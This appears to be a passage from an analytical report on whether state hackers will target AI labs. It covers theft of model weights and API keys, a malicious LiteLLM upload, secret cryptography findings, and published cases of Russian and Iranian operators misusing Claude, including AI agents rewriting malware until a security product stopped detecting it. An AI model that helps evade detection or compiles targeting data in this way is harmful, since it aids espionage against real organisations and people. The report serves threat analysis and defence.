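A sanctioned state could probably smuggle in 16 chips or rent them abroad under a false name. It could then use a stolen model to run a few dozen AI agents at once, which would be plenty for a team of hackers but far too few for a national chatbot or a large research programme. The stolen model would also become outdated as its developer released better ones. Russia, which has its own AI companies, is probably the best placed of the three to use stolen weights.

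Hackers have easier ways to get some of the same benefits:

| What they steal | What they gain | Chips they need | Can the developer stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's API key (a password that lets software use the model) | Use of the model, with the developer's safeguards | None | Yes, by cancelling the key |
| A large number of the model's answers | Material for training a weaker imitation | Enough to train the imitation | Partly, by blocking the accounts that collect them |
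| The weights | Use of the model without the developer watching | A few servers for a small team | No, once the copy has left |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Only one misuse case in the report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. It was a case of illicit distillation, the technique of training a model on another model's answers.

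In October an unidentified attacker uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. It was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. No one has publicly linked the attack to a state.

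If Washington ordered AI companies to verify the identity of everyone who uses their strongest models, Russian hackers who had been getting access through resellers or false accounts would probably lose it. Within weeks they could start stealing API keys from legitimate customers, perhaps through a supply-chain attack on a tool like LiteLLM. A customer would probably notice before the AI company did, because of an unexplained bill or a burst of unfamiliar requests. An attempt to steal the models' weights could take a year or more, and outsiders might see no sign of it.

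### Secret findings about cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

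More worryingly, VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

The discussions began in the summer but did not become public until the end of November. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week of warnings. On the Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. According to the joint statement, the other weaknesses were unrelated to that work. On the Wednesday, the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption at once, but it and other agencies also denied there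 was an "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any significant finding. Spies would still have reason to steal the existing results during a pause.

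These findings are an unusually good target for a foreign intelligence service. A working method of breaking encryption could let it read messages it intercepted years ago, and even a hint about which systems are weak could save its codebreakers a lot of time. Russia, Iran and North Korea would also want to know whether the United States could read their communications.

Notes are also easier to steal without being noticed than model weights. A hacker who sent out stolen data at only one megabit a second to avoid attention would need about 93 days to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model, but only eight seconds to copy a one-megabyte document describing a mathematical attack. The companies have made theft harder by restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their most capable models, but a single researcher's mailbox could still contain enough to help an adversary.

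Stealing the findings would bring limited gains. Russia, Iran and North Korea may not be able to carry out an attack if it needs as much computing power as the companies think. The findings will also lose value as organisations upgrade their systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing in the first half of 2027. They would keep some value because messages that spies recorded before the upgrades would remain at risk.

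Russia is the most likely of the three states to attempt the theft, through the SVR. This is an inference from the SVR's record, particularly its theft of email from Microsoft's senior leaders and security staff. Its hackers would probably target researchers' email, personal accounts and shared documents, and would have reason to start immediately, before companies tighten their security further. They might also target government officials who know about the findings, so the victim might not be an AI company.

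A DDoS attack or a wiper would be useless for this purpose. The first visible sign might be phishing messages to cryptographers, perhaps from someone posing as a colleague, or there might be no sign for months. If a break-in began on the day of the joint statement and took as long to detect as Mandiant's median espionage case, the victim would discover it on 6 April 2027.

### Exposing state hackers

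AI companies can see some of what state hackers do with their models and have started to publish what they find. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers, the group that France blames for the refrigeration attacks. Sabin reports that the hackers had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and develop hacking scripts.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes an Iran-linked user who collected public information about US naval forces in the region. Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, lists some of the contents of the resulting "targeting handbooks":

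- names of US personnel, taken from the captions of military photographs
- codes that identify ships and aircraft in tracking data
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images
- public websites that revealed naval movements

The user also asked Claude to compile known flaws in satellite terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial controllers that ships use. Anthropic banned the account and passed information to the authorities. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic has also disrupted Iranian attempts to use its models for state propaganda and for spying on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

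The same report exposed a Russian campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, the SVR's hackers, which is consistent with earlier public reporting. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They used Claude at every stage. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer detected it.

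Iranian hackers seem to have kept using Western models after OpenAI's ban. Recorded Future found signs that CyberAv3ngers had set up LiteLLM. It also saw traffic between servers that probably belong to the group and servers that host Claude.

Recorded Future has not determined whether Claude, ChatGPT or any other AI played a role in the attacks on European refrigeration systems. It is not certain that the Iranian servers belong to the group, and the traffic does not show what the hackers asked, what answers they got or whose account they used. No one has publicly linked the naval research to the attacks on commercial tankers, in which hackers reportedly got in through a different manufacturer's firewalls.

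The traffic is not evidence of an attack on Anthropic either, since hackers who use Claude send traffic to its servers just as ordinary customers do. It is also unclear whether Iranian use has grown during the war. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic did not publish overall figures on misuse, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical.

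Publishing details about hackers could still make an AI company a target in its own right. When Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft in 2023, it first looked for information about itself. Anthropic has described the same group's tools and victims in detail, so the group has a similar reason to read its investigators' email. Such espionage could start within days of a report, and the first sign might be a fake message to an investigator about a hacking case.

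Iran might prefer to embarrass the company. After the FBI seized Handala's web addresses, the group leaked old photos of the FBI's director. If an AI company published the names of Iranian hackers, a group like Handala could leak an executive's private email within days or weeks, especially if it had stolen the email earlier. The first sign would be a post on Telegram. This is speculation based on one precedent, and there is no public record of Iran retaliating against OpenAI in the two years since the ban.

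### Why a state might prefer the labs intact

State hackers have become customers of the companies they might attack. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used Claude for nearly everything, from finding victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Taking Claude offline could therefore disrupt Russia's own spying.

AI also makes research on industrial equipment cheap. The security company Claroty used it to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes for about $6, Sabin reports. Knowing what to look for probably made the second attempt faster, but the saving is still very large. A state that wants to sabotage industrial equipment therefore gains more from using a chatbot than from disabling it.

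This reason is weaker than it looks, because hackers can switch to other models. LiteLLM makes it easy to replace one company's model with another's, and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. Hackers whose accounts Anthropic has banned also lose nothing when Claude goes offline.

Spies have a better reason to avoid damage, because a wiper would end their access to the lab's future research. Fear of American retaliation may also restrain a government, as it probably did Russia in 2022. Hacktivists are less likely to care about losing access or provoking retaliation. A volunteer who wants publicity does not know which models the SVR is using, and may not mind interrupting its work.

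### The case that labs will be singled out

Most companies in the earlier cases were replaceable as targets. If Handala had failed to get into Stryker, it could have tried another American manufacturer, and North Korean thieves can rob any cryptocurrency exchange. But only a few organisations have the strongest unreleased models or know about the new weaknesses in cryptography. A spy who wants either has to attack one of those organisations, however good its defences are.

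The NSA has asked the labs to pause their research and is considering security clearances for researchers, which also signals that some of the research resembles military secrets. If researchers do need clearances, foreign intelligence services will have good reason to treat them much like employees of defence contractors, whom all three states already spy on. VandeHei notes that the labs still handle their own security and regulate themselves.

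A lab may also give an adversary several reasons to attack it at once, which a foreign spy chief could weigh together when choosing targets. Within a year, Anthropic's model was reportedly part of a targeting system used against Iran, its investigators exposed Russian and Iranian operations, and its researchers found secret weaknesses in cryptography. None of these has led to a publicly known attack on the company.

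AI could also increase the number of capable attackers. Anthropic reports that lone hacktivists and criminals can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, a lab could face serious attacks from groups that previously could only have taken its website offline.

### The case that attackers will keep choosing easier victims

Iran has had a reason to attack Anthropic since March, and by the autumn it had shown it was willing to cause damage in the West. But its known victims were mostly organisations with exposed equipment, such as water utilities and butchers. This is the best evidence that a grievance against AI companies does not by itself change whom a state attacks. Iran could have tried and failed, or its hackers could be hidden inside a lab today, but there is no public evidence of either.

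Hackers who want something from an AI company can usually get it more easily through its customers. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the North Korean hackers who misused Claude Code got into cryptocurrency firms without needing to break into Anthropic. They posed as recruiters and sent their victims to fake meeting pages with instructions to run a script that would supposedly fix a technical problem.

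As a rough illustration, suppose a team of hackers could spend a year attacking one lab, with a 1 percent chance of success, or make 26 two-week attempts on ordinary companies, each with a 30 percent chance. The team would average 7.8 successes against the companies, so the lab would be the better choice only if its secrets were worth more than about 780 times what one ordinary company has.

All of these figures are invented, but quite different ones would give the same result. Access to a commercial model is not worth that much more, because hackers can steal a key from any of thousands of customers. A way to read a rival government's messages might be, and so might the weights of an unreleased model, for a state with the chips and engineers to use them.

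This suggests that AI disputes will affect attackers differently. Hacktivists may briefly take a well-known chatbot offline, while thieves and saboteurs will mostly keep choosing weakly defended companies. The labs have most to fear from patient intelligence services that want something they can't get from an easier target. Among the three states, this threat comes mainly from Russia, although American officials seem more worried about China.
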